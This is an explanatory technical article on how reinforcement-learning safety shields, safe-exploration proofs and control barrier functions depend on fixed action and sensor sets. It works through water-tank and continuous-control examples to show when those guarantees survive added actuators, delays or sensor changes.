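# Safety guarantees in reinforcement learning when an agent's actions or sensors change

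## What do safety shields and safe-exploration proofs guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent gives a command, its surroundings change in response, and it receives a reading of the new situation and a numerical reward. Over many steps, it learns a policy, which is a rule that picks a command for each situation to collect as much reward as possible over time.

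The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a starting state, a set of actions A, a function P that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, and a reward function R. The agent tries to maximise the sum of future rewards, with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two sets describe the agent's hardware. The action space contains every command the agent can give across all its actuators (motors, valves, switches), and the observation space contains every reading it can receive from its sensors. Doing nothing normally counts as an action too, usually as a command of all zeros.

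Reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee safety, and penalising dangerous actions is not enough to do so. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025) explain in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the agent explores before it understands the consequences, and that even a trained agent may choose badly. Two lines of research offer proofs of safety. A shield is a component, computed from a model and a safety rule, that allows only actions from which safety can still be maintained. A safe-exploration proof covers a learning algorithm that gathers its own data and gradually widens the region it treats as safe. Both kinds of proof assume a fixed set of actions and a fixed set of sensor readings. In real machines these can change, sometimes in the middle of training, as when engineers fit a gripper, a valve sticks or a technician swaps a camera. Whether the proof still applies depends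 on which of its assumptions the change affects.

### Building a shield

Shields enforce safety rules, which have the form "something bad never happens". Such rules are enforceable because every violation shows up after finitely many steps. Once a tank has overflowed, for example, nothing later can undo the violation. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety rule, because no finite stretch of flight proves that the drone will never arrive. A safety rule can apply to a single moment (the water level never falls below one litre) or to a stretch of time (an open valve stays open for at least three seconds).

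Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield from such a rule and a rough model of the environment. The designer first defines an observer function, which gives every state of the MDP a label from a set L. The label keeps only safety-relevant information, for example the water level but not the price of electricity. The designer then writes two automata, which read a history one action-label pair at a time. One encodes the safety rule and enters an error state as soon as the history breaks it. The other, called the abstraction, is a simplified model of the environment. It may allow behaviour that never happens, but it must include every behaviour the real environment can show.

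The next step is to build a safety game, whose states combine one state from each automaton. At each turn the environment player picks the next label, the agent player picks an action, and both automata move. The agent player wins if the rule is never broken. It also wins if the environment player makes a move that the abstraction excludes, which puts the game in what Alshiekh and colleagues call a paradise state. It follows from their definitions that a shield in a paradise state has no basis for blocking any action, because every continuation counts as a win. The guarantee therefore ends the first time the real system does something that the abstraction excludes.

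Solving the game means finding the winning region W, the set of states from which the agent can stay safe forever, whatever the environment does. The computation works backwards from the states that already break the rule. It adds every state in which the environment can force a bad successor no matter which action the agent takes, and repeats until the set stops growing. The remaining states form W. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a drone that flies over a grid in a south-west wind. From one cell next to a building, the wind can turn both a move north and a move east into a crash. That cell is therefore dangerous, even though the drone has not yet crashed.

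Once W is available, the shield follows in one line. In game state g with label l, and with δ for the game's transition function, it permits the actions

λ(g, l) = {a ∈ A : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

that is, those whose successor lies in W. The proof of correctness is an induction. The run starts in W; from every state of W, and for every label, at least one action leads to another state of W, so the list is never empty; and every action on the list keeps the run inside. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For any blocked action they construct an environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything seen so far, in which that action leads to a violation with positive probability whatever the agent does next. In the actual environment the blocked action may be harmless. The designer's model just cannot exclude the bad case.

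A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, while a post-posed shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. Preemptive shielding needs a learning algorithm that accepts such a list. A post-posed shield works even with a finished policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) divides methods that correct the agent's choice into those that replace an unsafe action with any safe one and those that project it onto the nearest safe one. Safety filters correct actions in a similar way in continuous systems. In the paper's benchmarks, every variant stayed safe, and replacement performed best on average over five learning algorithms. The shield's placement affects how well the agent learns but not the safety argument, since in both cases only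 actions that lead into W reach the environment.

### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues use a hot-water tank as their running example. The tank holds 100 litres, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, outside the agent's control. The agent controls the inflow valve, which lets in between 1 and 2 litres each second when open and nothing when closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way, and the agent must learn to operate the valve so that the heater uses less energy.

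Suppose the valve is closed and the agent tries to open it. Once open, the valve must stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and none leave, so the level rises by 6 litres. The level must stay below 100 litres, and it could reach 99 from 93 but 100 from 94, so the shield blocks opening above 93. The shield also prevents the agent from closing the valve until the level reaches 4 litres. Alshiekh and colleagues give this figure without the calculation, but the same reasoning explains it. Once closed, the valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 1 litre a second can leave, so the level could fall from 4 litres to 1, the lowest allowed.

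The limit of 93 depends on the valve as well as the tank. A valve that could deliver 3 litres a second would lower it to 99 − 3 × 3 = 90, and the limit doesn't account for water from a second valve. The claim that a nearly empty tank can recover also assumes that an open valve supplies at least 1 litre a second and that at most 1 litre a second leaves.

The game for this tank has 602 states, most of them winning, and computing the shield took less than a second. In simulation, the learners found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but considerably sooner with it.

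### Shields that tolerate some risk

Absolute safety is sometimes out of reach. A drone cannot rule out that another aircraft will behave wildly. For such cases Könighofer and colleagues describe shields with a threshold ε: an action passes if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps stays at or below ε, on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, implement this in a Python library, TempestPy. They define the risk of action a in state s as

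risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a)(s′) · p(s′, h − 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and p is the smallest achievable probability of a violation in the steps that remain. The library computes these values once, before training begins, and stores them. During training a translation function, which the user has to write, turns each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up which actions are permissible there.

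The threshold limits the risk assessed at each step, but these risks accumulate over a run. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a chain of four steps in which action B carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and action A none. With ε = 0.1, the shield permits B every time because the agent could choose A at every later step. An agent that takes B at all four steps meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent. The risk over a run can therefore exceed the threshold unless the designer also accounts for repeated risks.

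### Proofs about exploration

A shield assumes that someone can specify in advance what the environment might do and which situations are dangerous. Safe-exploration algorithms address cases where part of this is unknown and the agent has to learn it without making a serious mistake. Krasowski and colleagues therefore classify the best-known of these algorithms as offering probabilistic guarantees, and reserve "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees.

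Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, proved an early result of this type. Their example is a rover on Mars. It knows where each move would take it on the map, but not how steep the ground is. Every state has an unknown safety value, which must stay above a threshold, and the rover takes noisy measurements of it. The proof depends on smoothness: the safety value cannot change by more than L for each unit of distance. If a measured spot has a value of at least 5, the threshold is 3 and L is 1 per metre, then everything within 2 metres must also be safe. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

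A rover can still get trapped on safe ground, such as a level crater floor it cannot climb out of. Turchetta and colleagues therefore let the rover enter a new state only if the state counts as safe, some action leads to it from the region already certified, and a sequence of actions leads back through safe states. Under their assumptions, the rover stays above the threshold along its whole path with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ the designer picks.

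In a test on real Martian terrain data, the algorithm explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path onward, and one without the safety condition drove over the crater's edge. The test is better evidence for the method than for the theorem, because it used a narrower margin of error than the theorem requires, to avoid excessive caution.

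*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) keeps the same conditions on safety, reach and return, but replaces the computationally demanding statistical methods with an estimator that updates in constant time. It again assumes a known transition function, a safe starting set and a known smoothness constant, and again guarantees safety at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. Its algorithm found nearly three times as many safe states as the older kind of method, with no safety violations.

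Other proofs drop the assumption that the agent knows where its actions lead. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017), the agent learns the dynamics from data. Safety here means what control engineers call stability, where the system stays within a region from which it returns to a resting point. The guarantee requires an initial policy that is already safe near that point, and a statistical model whose error bounds hold, with high probability, for every state and action.

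*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a cautious fallback policy, which may be trained in a simulator. The algorithm follows the learner's choices until the cost so far plus a pessimistic forecast of future cost would exceed a budget, then switches to the fallback. With probability 1 − δ, the expected total cost stays within the budget in every training episode. Unlike a guarantee that a tank never overflows, this still allows a single unlucky episode to exceed the budget.

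All of these guarantees need assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues point out that if the system can behave discontinuously, a slight change of policy may produce drastically different behaviour, and past data are then little help in predicting the next step. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that no policy can be certified as safe without structural assumptions about unknown dynamics.

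### The premises, and where the hardware enters

The correctness proof for shields does not depend on how the learner chooses from the list, so it covers a lookup table, a deep network and random choice alike. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, a shield depends on the inputs and outputs it monitors, the abstraction and the specification. One can therefore replace the learning algorithm without changing the safety proof. The proof does depend on the action set A, which is part of what both automata read, fixes the moves of the game, and appears in the definition of the shield's output.

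Neither literature sorts its premises by the hardware they mention, but the definitions make the sorting fairly straightforward:

| Premise | Guarantee | Involves the action set? | Involves the observation set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safety rule covers pairs of label and action | Shield | Yes | Yes, through the labels |
| The abstraction includes every response of the environment to every action | Shield | Yes | Yes, through the labels |
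| Sensor readings identify the current state, or its label | Both | No | Yes |
| The environment receives the command that the agent or shield sends | Both | Yes | No |
| The effects of actions do not change over time | Both | Yes | No |
| The run starts in a safe state | Both | Yes, since "safe" includes having a safe next move or a way back | No |
| The agent knows the transition function, or has a model with correct margins of error for every state and action | Safe exploration | Yes | No |
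| The safety value or cost varies smoothly, with a known constant | Safe exploration | Only where it depends on the action | No |
| Noise in the safety measurements has a known bound | Safe exploration with measured safety values | No | Yes |
| A safe route leads to each new state and back | Safe exploration on a known map | Yes | No |
| A first or fallback policy is safe | Safe exploration with unknown dynamics | Yes | Yes, if the policy reads sensors |

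Most rows contain a claim about the action set. Some of these claims are about all actions. The abstraction must cover the response to any command, and the learned model must have correct margins of error for every state-action pair. Adding an action can make these claims false. Other claims say that a suitable action exists, for instance that each state in W has a safe move or that each certified state has a way back. These can become false when an action is removed.

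The assumption that commands arrive as sent is easy to overlook because Alshiekh and colleagues do not list it. It is built into their formalism, in which the environment executes whatever action the shield outputs.

The table covers only safety. The argument that learning still converges under a shield is separate and, according to Könighofer and colleagues, requires the shield's restrictions to stay the same over time. That argument therefore does not hold across a change of shield during training, even if the agent remains safe.

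### Ways in which hardware can change

Research on agents with changing abilities has so far concentrated on performance, but it provides useful terms. *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set* (2019) extended the MDP to a set of actions that varies over time. In *Action-Adaptive Continual Learning*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish expansion, contraction, partial change (some actions are removed and others added) and complete change. Their example is a robot hand that goes from two fingers to four, or loses one. Replacing an actuator is normally a partial change, because it removes some actions and adds others.

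A new actuator complicates safety proofs because it changes the existing commands as well as adding new ones. For example, a robot arm that gains a gripper must then include a gripper setting in every command, so each old command can be sent only in combination with some gripper setting.

The other complication is that actuators may not carry out the agent's commands. Pan and colleagues assume that an action keeps its effect when the set of available actions changes. A stuck valve violates this assumption because the agent can still give every command it could before, so the action set A is the same, but the transition function P has changed. Könighofer and colleagues work with probabilities partly because they consider a model without such faults too optimistic and one in which parts always fail too pessimistic to be useful.

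An agent may gain a sensor or have one replaced. *Reward as Observation* (Byrd, Blevins and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has learned to navigate a corridor and then receives a camera with a wider field of view, or one that records depth as well as colour. The corridor, motors and reward stay the same, but an ordinary policy must be retrained from scratch because its input has a different form. *Transfer RL across Observation Feature Spaces via Model-Based Regularization* (2022) addresses the same problem in games, where new scenes, characters or obstacles alter what the agent sees. A shield for the corridor robot would still have a correct model of the corridor, but its mapping from sensor readings to model states would have been made for the old camera.

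## Does a shield still hold when the agent gains a new action?

The simplest change to an agent's hardware is to add an actuator to a machine that already runs under a shield. The old commands all still work, and the agent has more actions to choose from. Under the right premises, a short proof shows that this can only help, since the agent is free to ignore the new actuator. But those premises are easy to violate, and adding one valve to the water tank is enough to do it.

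### The favourable case

Call the old set of commands A and the set of settings of the new actuator B. As with the gripper, every command is now a pair (a, b). The proof needs four premises:

- The new actuator has a neutral setting, written 0, such as off or closed. With the actuator at 0, the system responds to each old command exactly as it did before.
- The environment gains no moves of its own.
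- The safety rule treats the pair (a, 0) as it treated a.
- When the new actuator goes into service, it is at 0 and the system is in the old winning region W.

Given these, every state in W is still winning. Alshiekh and colleagues keep the action set fixed and do not consider the question, but the result follows from their construction. Let D₀ be the set of states that already break the rule. The backward computation of dangerous states then proceeds in rounds:

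Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ {g : for some label l, δ(g, l, a) ∈ Dₖ for every a ∈ A}.

The new actuator changes the condition only by replacing "for every a ∈ A" with "for every pair (a, b)". These pairs include every (a, 0), which leads to the same successor as a did. So any state that is dangerous after k rounds of the new game was already dangerous after k rounds of the old one. The new actuator can therefore shrink the dangerous set and enlarge the winning region, but it can't do the opposite.

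The old shield also stays correct, provided it uses default deny, meaning it blocks any command it has no entry for. Its entries become the pairs (a, 0) for each a it used to permit. Each pair leads back into W, and every state in W has at least one such pair, so the original induction still holds.

The old shield no longer interferes as little as possible, because it now blocks some commands needlessly, including some of the original ones. Suppose the tank gets an extra inlet valve identical to the original. The old shield blocks any command to close the original valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres. With the extra valve open, at least 1 litre a second flows in and at most 1 flows out, so closing the original valve would be safe even at 1 litre, but the old shield still blocks it. The proof of minimal interference in Alshiekh and colleagues shows that executing a blocked command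 could lead to a violation whatever the learner does afterwards. That proof covers only the original commands, and a learner with a new command may be able to prevent the violation.

The premise most likely to fail in practice is that the new actuator has no effect at its neutral setting. A gripper adds weight to a robot arm even when it is switched off, and a closed valve can drip. Also, if the actuator must hold each setting for three seconds, an agent that has moved it away from 0 cannot return it at once. The proof does not cover the states reached in the meantime, so default deny has to apply from the start.

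### Who makes the new move

A more general theory of such comparisons is older than shields for reinforcement learning. In *Alternating Refinement Relations* (1998), Alur, Henzinger and colleagues ask when one system can stand in for another if several parties act in it, some working together and some against each other. Their answer, alternating simulation, is itself a game, played between an antagonist who looks for a difference and a protagonist who denies that there is one. Applied to an agent whose machine has changed, each round has four steps:

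1. The antagonist picks a command for the agent in the old system.
2. The protagonist picks a command for the agent in the new system.
3. The antagonist picks the environment's response in the new system.
4. The protagonist has to find a response that was possible in the old system and leads to a state with the same observable properties.

If the protagonist can do this forever, the agent can enforce in the new system whatever it could enforce in the old one. Alur and colleagues prove this and its converse for every property in a temporal logic that can express "the agent can stay out of unsafe states forever".

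Because of the order of the steps, giving the agent more moves can only help it, while giving the environment more moves can only harm the agent. A new command for the agent never comes up in step 1, so nothing has to match it. A new response by the environment does come up in step 3, and the protagonist loses if the old system had no counterpart.

The proof from the same game still works when the neutral setting has some effect, if the abstraction already allowed every response to (a, 0) as a response to a. Suppose the tank's real demand never exceeds 0.8 litres a second. If the closed drain drips 0.1 litres a second, the total outflow stays within the 0 to 1 litre a second that the abstraction assumes, and the proof holds. The proof does not cover a closed inlet valve that drips, because the level can then rise while the original valve is shut, which the abstraction excludes.

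Alur and colleagues give an example in which only who controls what changes. One process can switch a variable x from false to true, and another can do the same for y. In a variant, the second process sets both variables as long as both are false. Together the two processes can produce the same behaviour as before, but the second can now enforce outcomes it previously could not, and the first can enforce fewer. Judging whether a new actuator is harmless therefore requires knowing who commands it as well as what hardware is installed. Opening an extra valve is the agent's move if the agent operates the valve through the shield, but the environment's move if a separate timer does.

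A program can check alternating simulation on a finite model in polynomial time, so an engineer could use one to test the premises before keeping an old shield. If a machine has several controllers, checking each one separately may not be enough. Alur and colleagues show that two parties can each keep everything they could enforce alone and still lose something they could enforce together.

### A second valve and a drain

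Suppose the extra inlet valve is installed. It delivers up to 2 litres a second and must also hold each setting for three seconds. The shield still checks only commands to the original valve, so at 93 litres it lets the agent open that valve, as before. If the extra valve opens fully at the same moment and nobody draws water, the two valves together add 4 litres a second for three seconds. Those 12 litres would bring the total to 105 litres, 5 more than the tank holds.

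Every old entry in the shield is still correct for commands that keep the extra valve closed. The error is treating "open" as the complete command when the agent sent "open, open". Default deny prevents the overflow only if it applies to the whole pair. Using a separate shield for each valve does not help either if each was designed as though the other valve did not exist, because both would permit opening at 93.

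With both valves under one shield, the limit for opening them together is 99 − 12 = 87. The limit for opening the original valve alone now depends on how much longer the extra valve must stay open. If the extra valve opened one second earlier, it must run for two more seconds and can add 4 litres to the original valve's 6, so the limit is 89. If it opened two seconds earlier, the limit is 91. Once its three seconds are up, the agent can close it in the same step as it opens the original valve, so the limit returns to 93.

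These figures assume that the shield controls both valves. If another controller can leave the extra valve open indefinitely, no level is safe. With no demand, the extra valve's 2 litres a second would fill the tank from 1 litre to overflowing in 50 seconds, even if the original valve stayed shut.

A drain causes the opposite problem. Suppose it removes 2 litres a second when open, again with a three-second hold. The old shield allows the agent to close the inlet at 4 litres, on the assumption that at most 1 litre a second leaves. With the drain open, up to 3 litres a second can leave, which would empty the tank in under two seconds. Closing the inlet and opening the drain together therefore requires at least 1 + 3 × 3 = 10 litres. Opening the drain while the inlet stays open requires at least 7 litres, because at least 1 litre a second still flows in and the net loss is at most 2 litres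 a second.

The drain also makes some lost positions winnable. Suppose a tank holds 97 litres, and its inlet opened one second ago and must stay open for two more. Up to 4 more litres could flow in, raising the level to 101, so this state is dangerous in the old game. If the agent can open the drain, as much water leaves as can enter, and the state becomes safe.

If someone else controls the same drain, it can eliminate the winning region instead of enlarging it. Even with the inlet open, the worst case is a net loss of 2 litres a second for as long as the drain stays open, which empties a tank of 99 litres in 50 seconds. The winning region is then empty, so the design problem has no solution. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot exist where there is no safe action, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

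### The paradise state

When reality departs from the model, one would hope that a shield becomes stricter. In the construction of Alshiekh and colleagues it does the reverse. The cause is the definition of the states that count as safe in the game:

Fᵍ = (F × Q_M) ∪ (Q × (Q_M \ F_M)).

Here Q is the set of states of the safety rule's automaton, and F contains those in which the rule has not been broken. Q_M is the set of states of the abstraction, and F_M contains those in which everything so far has agreed with the model. The second part of the union contains the states reached after a move the model excludes. They merge into the single paradise state, which the game can never leave.

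A shield has to work only in environments that match its abstraction, so moves the abstraction rules out don't count against the agent. If they did, the designer would have to guard against a tank that fills from 1 litre to 100 in a second, and no state would be winning. Alshiekh and colleagues say that reaching the state that follows such a move in the field proves the abstraction wrong.

With new hardware, the abstraction is quite likely to be wrong. Suppose the tank is half full, the abstraction tracks the level litre by litre, and both valves are open while the shield monitors only one. The level rises from 50 to 54 litres in one second. The abstraction allows a rise of at most 2, so the game enters the paradise state. The level is still safe, but from now on the shield permits every action, including opening the valve at 98 litres, and nothing in the construction raises an alarm.

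TempestPy, the library of Pranger and Könighofer, behaves differently. It looks up its stored risks at each observation, so the shield would keep applying them after the jump to 54. That is better than permitting everything, but the risks are still for a tank with one valve, and the lookup does not show that the model has failed.

Adding a new command to the action set without describing its effects in the abstraction can be worse than not updating the shield at all. Alshiekh and colleagues send every transition that the abstraction leaves out to its error state, which the game counts as a win. The new command then looks like a guaranteed win from anywhere, so every state in which the rule is still intact becomes winning. The shield would even permit opening the old valve at 95 litres, because the agent could supposedly still escape in any later second by giving the new command. The shield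 therefore no longer plans ahead and blocks only commands that break the rule immediately.

By contrast, *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) states that the original algorithm blocks an action if the model has no transition for it. The two results differ because they treat missing transitions differently. The shield allows the action if a missing transition is represented as a move to the abstraction's error state, which counts in the agent's favour, but blocks it if the transition is simply left out, because no transition then keeps the game in a safe state. Anyone who extends an action set therefore needs to know which convention the software follows.

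In practice, some controllers have met their specifications by violating the assumptions of their model. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a toy forklift with a controller generated automatically from a specification. The specification assumed, among other things, that the station sensor does not change while the forklift stands still, and that a forklift moving forward eventually leaves the station. In some cases the real forklift stopped and did not move again. The paper attributes such behaviour to specifications that let the controller force the environment to violate an assumption, and it recommends finding these cases automatically so that an engineer can judge them.

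*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) argues instead that a system should keep trying to meet its guarantees after an assumption fails, because the environment is rarely as hostile as the worst case. A flight control system designed for 100 planes may cope with many more if they do not all declare an emergency at once. For the tank, this would mean that after a rise the model rules out, the shield returns to its strictest limits, or halts the learner and calls for help. Neither response restores the proof, but both require little extra work and treat the model's failure as a warning.

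### Shields that compare risks

Probabilistic shields have a different problem, even when the model of the new action is perfect. Adding an action never raises the lowest achievable risk, since the old actions are still available. But it can change which of the old actions are permitted, because some shields compare each action's risk with that of the safest one available.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, define such a rule. Let val(a) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation after action a, and let optval be the smallest such value among all actions in that state. The shield permits a if

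δ · val(a) ≤ optval,

for a δ between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. With δ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and with δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. They prefer this to a fixed limit because in some states every action is risky. A fixed limit could leave the agent with no permitted action there, whereas the relative rule always keeps the safest one.

Suppose that action A carries a 4 per cent risk and action B a 7 per cent risk. With δ = 0.5, the rule allows any action with up to twice the lowest risk, which is 8 per cent here, so both actions pass. Now the agent gains action C, which has a 1 per cent risk, while the risks of A and B stay the same. The limit drops to 2 per cent, so the rule now forbids A and B and allows only C, even though δ has not changed.

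How strong the effect is depends on the formula. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, compare probabilities of staying safe instead of risks. Their shield permits an action if its probability of staying safe is at least λ times the best available, with λ = 0.95 in their experiments. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed limit, but in a state where no action meets it, their shield falls back on the least unsafe ones. Applied to the same three actions, the rules give these results:

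| Rule | Permitted before C | Permitted after C |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues, δ = 0.5 | A, B | C |
| Tappler and colleagues, λ = 0.95 | A, B | A, C |
| Pranger and Könighofer, limit 5% | A | A, C |
| Pranger and Könighofer, limit 3% | A, as the least unsafe | C |

Only the 5 per cent limit still permits every action it permitted before. The last row shows that even a fixed limit can rule out an action it used to permit. Action A was permitted there only while no action met the limit.

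The extreme case is a new action with no risk within the shield's horizon, such as an emergency brake. Then optval is 0, and the rule of Jansen and colleagues blocks every action with any risk unless δ is exactly 0. They suggest loosening the shield step by step when the agent stops making progress, but with a riskless action available, this would have no effect until δ reached 0, at which point the shield would block nothing. The rule of Tappler and colleagues would still allow risks of up to 5 per cent.

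A new action can also make old ones more acceptable. An action's value is calculated assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards, so if C is also available in later states, the risks of A and B may fall. Old actions can therefore gain or lose permission when a new one is added, so the permissions have to be recomputed.

If the old shield keeps its stored list and ignores C, it does not fail in absolute terms, because A and B are no riskier than they were under the premises of the favourable case. However, the shield can no longer guarantee that every permitted action is close to the safest available. Updating the list also carries a risk, because the risk estimate for C comes from the newest part of the model, which is probably also the least tested. If C's true risk is 10 per cent rather than the estimated 1 per cent, the updated rule of Jansen and colleagues has removed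 two better actions and left the agent with the worst of the three.

### What default deny costs

Default deny keeps the old guarantee but prevents the agent from using the new actuator. A preemptive shield never lists the new command, so the agent never tries it. Under a post-posed shield, the agent can propose the command, but the shield replaces it with an old one. Alshiekh and colleagues offer two ways of scoring the proposal. One is a punishment, which teaches the agent to avoid the new command. The other is the reward that the replacement earned, which makes the new command look as good as the replacement. Neither score reflects what the new actuator does. Learning may well converge as before, because the shield's restrictions have not changed, but the resulting policy is only the best one available without the new actuator.

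To make use of the new action, someone has to model it and recompute the shield, or let the agent try it and learn from the data. Researchers who learn their models during training have faced the same problem with untried actions, and they have mostly relaxed default deny, the rule that blocks such actions. Waga and colleagues treat the unknown result of an untried action as safe, because blocking it would prevent necessary exploration. Tappler and colleagues assume during training that an untried action leaves safety unchanged, and they treat it as a violation only in the final shield, after training.

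The drawback is that accidents happen while the agent learns. In a small grid world with a second robot moving at random, the shield built by Waga and colleagues reduced the average number of training episodes with undesired behaviour from 6,996 to 5,623. In a car-racing task the reduction was much larger, about 77 per cent. Tappler and colleagues started their agents with a shield that allowed everything, and in mazes lined with pits the agents consistently fell in early in training. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the same trade-off between safety and exploration, because its agent has to gather data beyond the actions its shield allows.

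## Does a proof about continuous motion survive a new actuator?

A program can compute the water tank's shield because the game has only 602 states. The position and speed of a car or a quadcopter can take any value, and its commands are usually numbers too, such as a force or a steering angle. Engineers protect such machines with safety filters, which change the controller's proposed command only when safety requires it.

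Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a collision avoidance system that saved a pilot's life. In May 2016 a student flying an F-16 fighter passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a dive. The system took over, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs and colleagues point out that, as with a shield, a new main controller needs no new safety proof. The same is not true of a new actuator, because the set of safe states depends on the set U of possible inputs, which engineers fix in advance from the machine's physical limits.

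Three kinds of proof are in common use for continuous motion, and a new actuator affects each of them differently.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function is a function h of the state x that is zero or positive exactly where the state counts as safe. For a robot near a wall, h could be the distance to the wall. The machine moves according to

x′ = f(x) + g(x)u,

where x′ is the rate of change of the state, f(x) is the motion without any input, and g(x) describes how the input u acts. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2015), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, require that at every state in a region containing the safe set

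sup over u ∈ U of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))] ≥ 0.

The first two terms add up to the rate at which h changes under the input u. The function α increases with h and is zero at h = 0. The condition therefore means that some available input always keeps h from falling faster than α(h). The closer h gets to 0, the more slowly it must fall, and at h = 0 it may not fall at all. The filter passes every input that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. If α(h) is a constant λ times h, the proof is that h(t) can never drop below h(0)e^(−λt), which is never negative.

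Adding a second input w makes the supremum run over pairs (u, w). If w = 0 is allowed and leaves the old motion unchanged, the pairs (u, 0) give the same values as before, so the supremum can't fall and h is still a control barrier function. The old filter also stays correct if it holds w at zero. Xu and colleagues keep U fixed, but the result for a larger input set follows directly from their definition, by the same argument as for the tank. In *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with Multiple Control Inputs*, Xiao, Cassandras and colleagues (2022) use the same method in design, fixing an input at zero if they don't want the filter to rely on it.

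The new input may also make safety possible where it was impossible before. For example, if a system follows x′ = u − 1, with u between 0 and 0.5, then x falls by at least 0.5 per second whatever the agent does, so no filter can keep x ≥ 0 indefinitely. Adding a second input w between 0 and 1 gives x′ = u + w − 1, and the agent can then hold x at zero by setting u + w = 1.

### An input that bypasses the filter

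The result changes if the old filter stays in place and the new input bypasses it. Suppose x′ = u + w, where w is the new input, the state must satisfy x ≥ 0, and the filter was designed for u alone. With h = x and α(h) = h, the filter requires u ≥ −x. If a learner always picks the lowest permitted command, u = −x, then without w the state approaches zero but never crosses it.

With w stuck at −0.5, the motion becomes x′ = −x − 0.5. A run that starts at x = 1 crosses zero after 1.1 seconds and settles at x = −0.5, even though the learner never breaks the filter's rule. The filter requires a positive u once x is negative, but that u only balances w when x reaches −0.5.

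Kolathaya and Ames (2018) study the general case in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*. They treat whatever enters after the filter as a disturbance d. Under their conditions, the state stays within a set slightly larger than the safe set, and the enlargement depends on the largest size of d. For the example above, their formula gives x ≥ −0.5, which matches the calculation.

The breach can be larger. In another of their examples, x′ = −x + x²u with the rule x ≤ 2, the filter can leave u = 0 because x then shrinks by itself. But if a disturbance d = 1 is added to u at x = 2, x grows without limit, since the factor x² amplifies the disturbance as x increases. A different controller, u = −x², keeps x at or below 2.25 under the same disturbance. Both controllers keep the original system safe, so a safety proof for that system doesn't show which one would tolerate an added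 disturbance.

Xu and colleagues also show that the old controller keeps the system in the safe set if the disturbance is small enough and fades to zero at the set's boundary. An extra motor that cuts out near the wall could meet this condition, but someone would have to prove that it cuts out in time.

The usual remedy is a buffer. In the first example, requiring u ≥ 0.5 − x keeps x at or above zero for any w of −0.5 or more. The designer must know how strong w is to choose the right buffer. The actuator must also be able to bring u to 0.5, because no buffer is large enough if u can only reach 0.3.

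### Actuators that respond late

The proofs so far assume that an actuator delivers its commanded value at once, but real motors and valves take time to reach it. Suppose the actuator delivers v instead of the commanded u, so that x′ = v, and v approaches u according to v′ = (u − v)/τ. The time constant τ is how long the actuator takes to cover about 63 per cent of the way to a new command.

Suppose x starts at 1 and v at −1, and the learner again chooses u = −x throughout. With τ = 1 second, x crosses zero after about 1.2 seconds and falls to about −0.30, because the actuator is still delivering the faster speed that the filter permitted earlier. With τ = 0.25 seconds or less, x never crosses zero. An engineer who replaces a quick motor with a slower one can therefore lose the guarantee even if both motors accept the same commands.

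*Control Barrier Functions With Unmodeled Dynamics Using Integral Quadratic Constraints* (Seiler, Jankovic and Hellstrom, 2021) shows in simulation how an actuator delay can make a safety filter fail. The filter keeps a point mass clear of a circular obstacle when forces act immediately. With a delay of 0.13 seconds, the mass cuts slightly into the obstacle and the commands oscillate while the filter is active. Longer delays cause larger violations. The paper's remedy is to bound the gap between the commanded and the delivered input over time, and to require a new filter condition to hold for every gap within that bound. This can cover an unknown delay up to a stated maximum, but it is more cautious than a method designed for the exact delay.

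*Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (2024) gives a condition for machines in which a low-level controller carries out the filter's commands. If the error between the actual and the safe velocity shrinks at a rate λ greater than the barrier's rate α, safety carries over from the simplified model to the full machine. For a plain lag, having 1/τ greater than α isn't enough to meet this condition, because the safe velocity keeps changing while the actuator follows it, so the error doesn't simply decay. In the example above, α is 1, but 1/τ has to be at least 4.

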